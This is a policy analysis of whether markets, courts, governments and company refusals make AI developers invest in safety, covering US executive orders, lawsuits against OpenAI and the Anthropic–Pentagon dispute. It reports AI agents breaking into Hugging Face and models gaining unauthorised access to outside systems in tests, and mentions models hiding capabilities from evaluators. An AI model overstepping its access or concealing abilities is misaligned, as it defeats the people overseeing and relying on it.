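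Large customers mostly publicise how well AI performs. The insurer AIG reports that Claude made underwriting work eight to ten times faster in an 18-month trial. Dubach lists Pfizer, United Airlines and Novo Nordisk as customers too, and says companies awarded such contracts by comparing competing products. Companies like these also have good reasons to want reliable AI that keeps their data private. An airline that gives passengers false information has to deal with the complaints, and a drug company does not want its unpublished research to leak.

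Safeguards against biological weapons give AIG no special benefit. Its underwriters will never ask for help with a pathogen, and if someone else does, AIG is no more likely to be a victim than any other company. A ban on mass surveillance also gives AIG no special benefit, because it protects people who may have no connection to Anthropic. A buyer might pay for such safeguards out of principle or to protect its reputation, but they don't improve the service it receives.

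Law can make customers responsible for some harms to other people. A bank that is liable when its loan software discriminates against applicants has a reason to ask for software that does not. Demand for safety in regulated industries may therefore come as much from regulation as from the market. This works only where someone can trace the harm to the customer's own use of the system, so it would not help with a weapon that an unrelated person built using the same model.

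American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models fits this pattern. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees published a report on the trend, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs found that both start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they work well and are cheap and easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The developers of such models got some of the worst grades in the Future of Life Institute's safety review.

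The chairs regard the trend as a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They have a political interest in making the trend look large, and a few well-known examples are not enough to show how much of the market has switched. The companies that switched may still care about some aspects of safety. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines does not have to send its customers' data to any AI developer, so the cheaper option can also be more private. The company may give up protection against misuse, but a business that answers questions about holiday rentals has little need for that protection.

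The chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Either step might reduce dependence on China. But an American open-weight model without good safeguards would protect the public from misuse no better than a Chinese one.

### Making developers pay for harm

Even if customers will not pay to protect other people, courts can make developers compensate those who are injured. Suppose a safeguard costs $4 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 3% to 1%. If the accident would cost people outside the company $500 million, the safeguard prevents an average of $10 million of harm a year (2% of $500 million), well above its cost.

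A company that expects to pay for all of this harm will install the safeguard. But victims often fail to prove who harmed them, or cannot afford to sue. If the company expects to pay only 30% of the harm, it saves $3 million and will skip the safeguard. A court could correct for this by awarding more than the actual loss in the cases that victims win.

Larger court awards cannot make a company account for the full harm when that harm exceeds what the company is worth. If a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion, a safeguard that lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points prevents $20 billion of harm on average. But a company worth $1.3 trillion can lose no more than that, so the safeguard saves its owners at most $1.3 billion. If the safeguard cost $2 billion, they would turn it down, even though that is a tenth of its value to the world.

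Liability therefore has the least effect on small companies, which have little to lose. In September 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, the same safeguard would have been worth at most $183 million to its owners. A company has more reason to avoid ruin as its value grows, but it usually gains that value by building stronger models.

Insurance normally helps with losses that one company cannot cover, and charging careless clients more gives them a reason to improve. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate." Insurance can still encourage care over the ordinary accidents that insurers can pay for. For the largest accidents, the proposal to charge developers in advance would need backing from a government or some other very large fund.

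### The lawsuits of November 2026

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The state alleges that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

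According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investors more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. If this is true, investors got a fuller account of the risks than members of the public who might be harmed.

According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major developer has found. It points to the technical reports it published and the safeguards it has strengthened since. Its argument has some support, as Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Penalising one company could put it at a disadvantage against rivals with the same fault, but those rivals are subject to the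 same state law and would have reason to take note.

The fines could be trivial or enormous, depending on how a court counts violations. California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. Counting 80 incidents as 80 violations would bring the total to $400,000, which OpenAI earned about every 16 minutes in 2025. Counting a million misled users would bring it to $5 billion. Actual losses from the break-in seem to have been small, since Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications. Ordinary damages would therefore do little to punish even an alarming near miss.

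California is also asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to take any profits from the alleged violations. An order to change practices does not depend on how much the company can pay, and a court can issue it before a catastrophe happens.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They base their case on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti).

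Using those warnings as evidence could discourage companies from giving them. Executives who fear a lawsuit may stop discussing danger publicly, and engineers may become more careful about what they write down. Disclosure rules encourage listed companies to be open, because shareholders can sue a company that hides a serious risk. That protection is weaker at OpenAI, which is not yet listed.

Neither case had reached a judgment by early December. The non-profits' suit looks harder to win than the other, because they are asking for a drastic remedy against an industry whose products are widely and lawfully used. If they won, the order would bind five competitors at once, so none would fall behind the other four by obeying it. Developers outside the case, including the Chinese companies whose models Airbnb and DoorDash use, could continue as before.

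## Government records: what states reward and restrict

A national government can make rules for every developer in the country, while a court order binds only the companies in the case. The US government's choices matter most because the leading developers are American. It required reports from them in 2023, required almost nothing in 2025, and moved partly back towards review in 2026.

| Document | What developers had to do | What it removed or targeted | Main reason given |
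|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Report training plans, security and test results | Nothing | The benefits of AI depend on managing its risks |
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | Nothing | Measures taken under the 2023 order | Earlier policies held back innovation |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Show that models are free of ideological bias, to win federal contracts | Federal rules that hinder AI | America must have the most powerful AI |
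| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Nothing | State AI laws | The country is in a race, and 50 sets of rules slow it down |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Offer powerful models for early review, if they choose | Nothing | New abilities create national security risks |

### From safety reports to "dominance"

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, required the Commerce Department to make developers of very large models report how they trained them, how they protected the weights from theft, and what they found in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Until the department chose its own threshold, the rules covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters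 capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full capacity, such a cluster would take about 12 days to train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold.

Developers did not need a licence, and a company that reported alarming test results could still release its model, because the rules gave the government no new power to stop it. The rules covered a wide range of dangers, including biological weapons, hacking and models that evade human control through deception. Biden also directed agencies to protect people from discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. He wanted the United States to lead in AI, and he counted developing safeguards as part of leading.

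Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. His administration called the order's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome", according to PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry. On 23 January, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to identify any government actions taken under Biden's order that stood in the way of this policy, and suspend, revise or rescind them.

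The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) followed in July. It recommended that agencies consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend AI-related money, and that they review Biden-era investigations of companies. It also recommended deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an order to help American companies sell AI abroad.

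The plan still includes safety research, through a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack led by the Pentagon's research agency. The stated reason is that nobody can fully explain why a model gives a particular answer, which makes it risky to use in defence. Premise 2 of the parallel claim would not rule out this work, because a military, like an insurer, has its own reason to pay for reliable AI. The research protects soldiers from faults in their own equipment, but whether it protects anyone else depends on what the military does with the system.

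### The campaign against state laws

With little federal regulation, states began writing their own AI laws. California, for example, now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband funding from the states that have them. He cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a harmful law, arguing that it might force models to produce false results.

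The complaint about 50 sets of rules has some merit, because a small company that has to satisfy many regulators may spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on testing. A single national standard would avoid that, but the administration began its campaign before one existed. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the result depends on judges and Congress. In the meantime, the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may discourage other states from acting.

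In March, the White House (2026) proposed a national standard that would require little of AI developers. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. States could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, but they could not penalise a developer when someone else breaks the law using its model. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital, a state would have less power to make the developer bear any of the cost, and customers seldom pay for protection against that kind of harm.

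### Why review came back

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 changed the politics of AI. A model that finds thousands of software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and the targets include the government's own networks. On 5 May the Commerce Department's testing centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that the government license AI models much as it approves new medicines. The tech industry and other White House officials objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

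A draft order in May would have given the government 90 days to examine a new model. Trump dropped it, saying he was concerned about innovation. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his White House post in March, helped persuade him to shelve it and withdrew his opposition once officials cut the period to 30 days.

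Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) uses secret tests to decide which models have dangerous hacking abilities. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with "trusted partners", who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. Trump explicitly ruled out any compulsory licence.

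Thirty days is little time to prepare, because software maintainers are slow to repair the flaws that AI finds. According to the Brennan Center, the government had also cut a third of the staff at the agency that protects civilian networks, and it wanted to cut the agency's budget by another $700 million.

The review soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, apparently after another company warned of a loophole in their safeguards. The ban forced Anthropic to withdraw the models from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this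 "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

A government that had promised not to interfere withdrew one leading model from the public and delayed another by at least 12 days. This is better evidence against the parallel claim than most company promises, because it shows that somebody outside the companies can make them wait. But the government restricted who could use the models without stopping either company from training stronger ones.

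The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Just Security points out that the June order cites no law that would allow such a system, so the order could not have created one by itself. Commerce instead acted against Anthropic under export law. Export law is well suited to keeping technology from foreigners, but it gives the government no obvious way to protect Americans from a biased loan model or a chatbot that encourages dependence.

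### A secret rule for closed models

The White House finished its framework for reviewing AI models in August but would not publish it, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that even much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked which models it covered and whether it limited sharing with other governments.

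Keeping some test questions secret makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to hide what it can do. A secret threshold is harder to defend, because a company cannot tell whether its rivals face the same limit, so the framework does little to reduce the pressure to race. Secrecy also makes favouritism easier. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release a similar one. Companies that expect this have a reason to spend money on pleasing the president as well as on passing the tests.

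Open-weight models are exempt altogether, sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so nobody has to warn defenders about the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove. A month's warning about a closed model still helps, because defenders can start repairs before an open-weight version appears.

The secret benchmark measures only hacking ability. Biden's definition had also included biological weapons and escape from human control, which the June order doesn't mention. One likely explanation is that hacking can harm the government's own networks, which gives it a selfish reason to act. Another is that Mythos had demonstrated the hacking threat to officials, while loss of control was still largely a forecast in June. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was both a hacking incident and a failure of control, so it could test these explanations. If officials extend the benchmark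 to models that evade control, the lack of a demonstration was probably the main obstacle.

Some members of Congress want to go further. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing, and another bill would require the Commerce Department to report serious incidents to Congress, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Published legal requirements would be much harder for a president to change or apply selectively. A separate accord that the White House and the leading developers agreed to in September also provides for audits.

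### Must a country lead before it can be careful?

The presidential orders of 2025 present winning the AI race as the goal and regulation as an obstacle. A better argument for racing is that a lead can help make AI safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leading country could use up part of its lead to get safety right and could negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

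Suppose that making a powerful system safe takes six extra months. A country that is 12 months ahead can spend the six months and still finish first, but a country that is two months ahead would finish behind its rival, which may be less careful. The 2013 race model supports this reasoning, since the leader in that model takes more precautions as its lead grows. On this view, a country that slows down too early uses up lead time that it will need most when its models become most dangerous.

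The argument depends on the leader using its lead for safety work. White House policy is to "sustain and enhance" American dominance, but the White House has not said how large a lead would permit a slower pace. A rival may also speed up in response to a faster leader, which would leave both countries with less time and the lead no larger.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) goes further and argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. It accepts two assumptions that advocates of racing make: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. It derives the following dangers from these assumptions.

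- **War.** If one country is about to gain the power to disarm its rivals, the rivals have a strong reason to attack its data centres first. They would hold back only if they did not understand the danger, did not know about the project or thought that they could win the race themselves.
- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat a superpower's military could also defeat the country that built it. The advantage would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when people are most likely to lose control.
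- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of such a system would have as much power over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies. An American victory might therefore end the democracy that it was supposed to protect.

If Katzke and Futerman are right, even winning the race is worse than having no race. They call this a trust dilemma. The table shows invented payoffs for one country.

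| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. The country should hold back if p is above 50%. Inspections help because they give each side a reason to believe that p is high. But if winning alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 1 + 4p, which is always more than 4p. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone could not solve. The two sides in this debate disagree mainly about whether winning alone is worth more or less than 4, the value of both countries holding back.

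What governments believe about the number also determines whether they race. A president who thinks engineers will keep control of superintelligence, and that his own side will use it well, will see a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore more useful as advice than as a prediction.

Their hope for inspections is also less realistic now. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. In 2026 the most capable models are commercial products, and Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI. An inspector visiting a data centre would have to work out whether its computers were serving customers or training the next model.

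### Is China racing?

In a trust dilemma, a country has no reason to race against a rival that is holding back. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese officials do not talk publicly as if they were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Many of those actors work in the technology industry, which benefits when politicians fear that regulation will help a foreign rival.

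Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, and a country that is behind has reasons to play down its ambitions. But the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in an all-out race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

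Their triple risk is losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of the AI. They are less sure about war than Katzke and Futerman are, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power would be extraordinarily dangerous. They object that Aschenbrenner never explained how Washington would get Beijing to accept American safety rules. For that to happen, China would have to watch the United States approach a decisive advantage without attacking, and then either give in to pressure or lose a war whose damage America could bear.

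Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share their safety research even without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence, because no country wants its rival to lose control of one. Safety research is a public good, but sharing it also protects the country that shares it. However, Stafford and colleagues found that a partial safety improvement may tempt a rival to deploy a system it would otherwise have considered too risky.

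### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Other governments also pay for faster AI while regulating some of its uses. The table compares some of their main measures.

| | Pays for | Requires | Has postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | A national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, created in 2025 | Security assessments for public services that could sway opinion | A general AI law |
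| European Union | A planned €20 billion for very large AI data centres | Risk assessments, testing and incident reports for the largest models | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| United Kingdom | A planned 20-fold increase in public computing power by 2030 | No tests of frontier models before release | A promised law on the most powerful models |

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require some providers to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state. Providers must also ensure that their output upholds "core socialist values", so the assessment protects the Communist Party's control of public debate as well as the people who use the service. The rules exempt research and services not offered to the public in China, so a Chinese laboratory can train a much stronger model for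 its own use without an assessment. The government had planned a general AI law but dropped it from its legislative programme in 2025.

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) comes closest to a common rule for frontier developers. It covers any company that sells a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. Since August 2025, companies have had extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. They must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would have been about $390 million for OpenAI in 2025.

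The Act also bans some harmful uses, including the mass scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, the practice Clearview is known for. But it exempts systems that governments use only for military or national security purposes, and those governments are some of the most powerful customers. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring by up to 16 months. PPC Land reports that an agreement on the deadlines followed in May 2026. The delay affects people whom an algorithm may wrongly reject for a job or a loan, but it doesn't change the duties of frontier developers.

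Europe's dependence on American companies limits what it can do. Anthropic told the European Commission that it could examine Mythos only with the US government's permission, according to people familiar with the talks in a CNBC report cited by PPC Land. They said the US government opposed sharing the model widely with foreign governments because it wanted to remain the leader in AI. Until the Commission announced an agreement on 1 June, European officials had less access than American ones to a model that could find flaws in software used on both continents.

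Britain has emphasized expertise more than law. Its AI Security Institute has tested many leading models, but it relies on developers' voluntary cooperation and cannot block a release. In July 2024 the government promised to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Meanwhile, its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) called for expanding computing power and the use of AI across the economy. The institute's findings still help people outside Britain, because it publishes many of them and works with developers to fix the weaknesses it finds.

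### Slowing other people's work

Governments that hesitate to slow their own AI companies are much more willing to slow foreign ones. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been using data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips they could not import. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

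That would be a far longer delay than any safety framework is known to have caused. The rule is meant to preserve an American lead, but it does not say how American companies must use the extra time. Everyone gains if they spend it on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but if they spend it on capability, the rule only changes who is ahead. As a side effect, the rule may also delay the spread of dangerous abilities by slowing Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models.

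The US government has also tried to slow research at home in a narrow field. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). A small team coordinating with the agency would do any further work. The companies had told the government that their models had found weaknesses in encryption methods, which protect bank transfers, private messages and state secrets.

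OpenAI and Anthropic answered on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

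A short delay before publication could protect everyone who uses encryption by giving engineers time to replace the weak methods. But the NSA also breaks codes, so if the small team's findings stayed secret for long, the agency might benefit from the unpublished weaknesses while the public kept relying on flawed encryption. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She reasoned that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

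The broadest proposal to slow capability work is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill's definition is broad enough to cover existing systems. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, the step that could make progress hardest to control.

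Unlike the chip rule, the Act would restrain the companies that are furthest ahead, and people in every country would share the benefit. It would apply to all American developers, but foreign ones could continue. Since the best Chinese models are only some months behind, a ban in one country might gain little time. Export controls could extend that time by slowing the companies outside the ban. Together, the two measures would come closer than either does alone to what Aschenbrenner had in mind, a country that uses its lead to be cautious.

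## Case reports: whether refusing a use prevents it

A developer can only decline to supply AI for a use, while a legislature can ban that use for everyone. A customer who is refused may give up, wait, pay more for something worse, or buy from somebody else. Even if a rival steps in at once, the refusal may do some good, because the rival may attach its own conditions.

Whether refusals prevent a use depends heavily on how many companies could supply it. Suppose each company able to build a certain surveillance tool has an 80% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. If only one company could build it, the tool would probably never exist. With five companies, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and with ten it is 11%, so the customer would usually get the tool even though most of the companies refused. Real companies also react to one another's decisions. One refusal may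 embarrass others into refusing, or it may leave a bigger contract for whoever accepts.

### The completion conjecture

The most sceptical view is that refusals never prevent anything, because someone eventually builds whatever people can build. Nick Bostrom's more precise version, the technology completion conjecture, is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort more or less stops. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of Charles Babbage, who envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991.

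The example also shows that the conjecture is little help in judging refusals. Babbage's machine took about 170 years, and delaying a harmful use of AI for that long would be worthwhile. The conjecture also concerns capability rather than use, and many states that could make nerve gas have never used it. Sandberg treats the conjecture as a reason for coordinated efforts to stop it from coming true, since some possible technologies might end civilisation. It would be more useful for a company deciding whether to refuse a contract to estimate how long refusing would delay the customer.

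### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to identify objects in drone video using computer vision. Google supplied some of the technology. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the work (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). That June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract after it expired in March 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, though it said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

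Maven continued without Google. Business Insider reported in December 2019 that Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to governments, had taken over Google's work. Palantir's Maven Smart System now supplies armed forces with intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, and its Maven-related contracts have a potential value of more than $1 billion, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Google's original contract was reportedly worth about $9 million. Google was among the best companies at image recognition, so Maven might have advanced faster with its help, but there is no public sign of a pause. Because Google chose to finish its contract, the Pentagon had nine months to find a replacement.

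The pressure for the withdrawal came from employees, and their views were common in the field. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers in 2019 and found that 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation took up such weapons. Saying this in a survey is easier than doing it, and only 17% of the researchers invited took part. Still, a company that depends on scarce staff has to take the threat seriously. But a refusal driven by staff does not spread to companies whose employees joined because they wanted to do military work.

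Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote at the time that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that they thought democracies should win it. This is premise 4 of the parallel claim, a premise Google had once acted against. By May 2026 the Pentagon had lined up Google and other companies to replace Anthropic, the next developer after Google to refuse.

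### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

The cause of the Minab strike is in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran on Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to a June report in The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part,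 if any, Claude had played in the strike.

These explanations are compatible. Out-of-date intelligence can lead to deaths without any AI, but 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. To spend an hour checking each target, the military would need about 42 people on duty at all times. It is not publicly known whether the military had that many people, or whether they had time to question what the system showed them.

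Neither company's restraint kept AI out of this war. Google withdrew and left the work to others. Anthropic's restrictions ruled out lethal weapons that act without a person in charge, but allowed the military to use Claude for analysis that helps people choose targets. If over-reliance on AI did contribute to the deaths at Minab, that over-reliance occurred in a use that Anthropic, the most restrictive supplier, allowed.

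### What Anthropic refused

Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems in early 2026, where it ran through a partnership with Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). A refusal should work best when there is a single supplier and no ready alternative, and this case comes close to that.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Anthropic's policy for military users already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued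 that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI. In effect, the Pentagon had announced that it would refuse any limits a supplier set on lawful uses, so a supplier that wanted such limits could no longer hope that its rivals would ask for the same ones.

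At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created for companies through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

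Anthropic continued to refuse. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. The formal designation followed in March.

### What replaced Claude

Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, Axios reported. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, for "lawful operational use" on those networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

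Putting the new models to work took longer. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explained that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Air Force Times reported in March that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven and that some military staff were "slow-rolling" the change. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was nearly complete. A BBC report, summarised in Korean in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), said the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, more than a month after its target.

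The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Anthropic, though its leaders had expected this to be easy. It kept using Claude in the meantime, so the slow replacement did little to delay anything Anthropic had refused to do.

What happened to the refused uses is much less clear. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used any company's model for mass surveillance of Americans or to direct weapons without human control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims the same two limits as Anthropic and adds a third, on automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores. It also says OpenAI can enforce its limits better, because it supplies the models only through the cloud, behind filters it runs, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the users. Anthropic's limits existed only in a contract, and the California court found that Anthropic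 could neither see the military's prompts nor enforce its policy by technical means. If OpenAI's description is accurate and it uses these powers, its limits are better enforced than Anthropic's were.

Critics doubted that the limits meant much. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", and at first it ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* points out that the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and believed it needed no warrant. A ban on unlawful surveillance does not cover surveillance that the government considers lawful. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI offered no proof that the contract protected the company's limits. The part of the contract that would settle whether OpenAI's filters may block a lawful use is not public.

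The use of purchased data had also been the main obstacle in the talks with Anthropic, according to press accounts that Transformer quotes. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to make a binding promise not to use Claude on commercial data about Americans, and the talks ended without one. On 2 March, three days later, OpenAI announced an addition to its contract that bars deliberate tracking of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired" personal information. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

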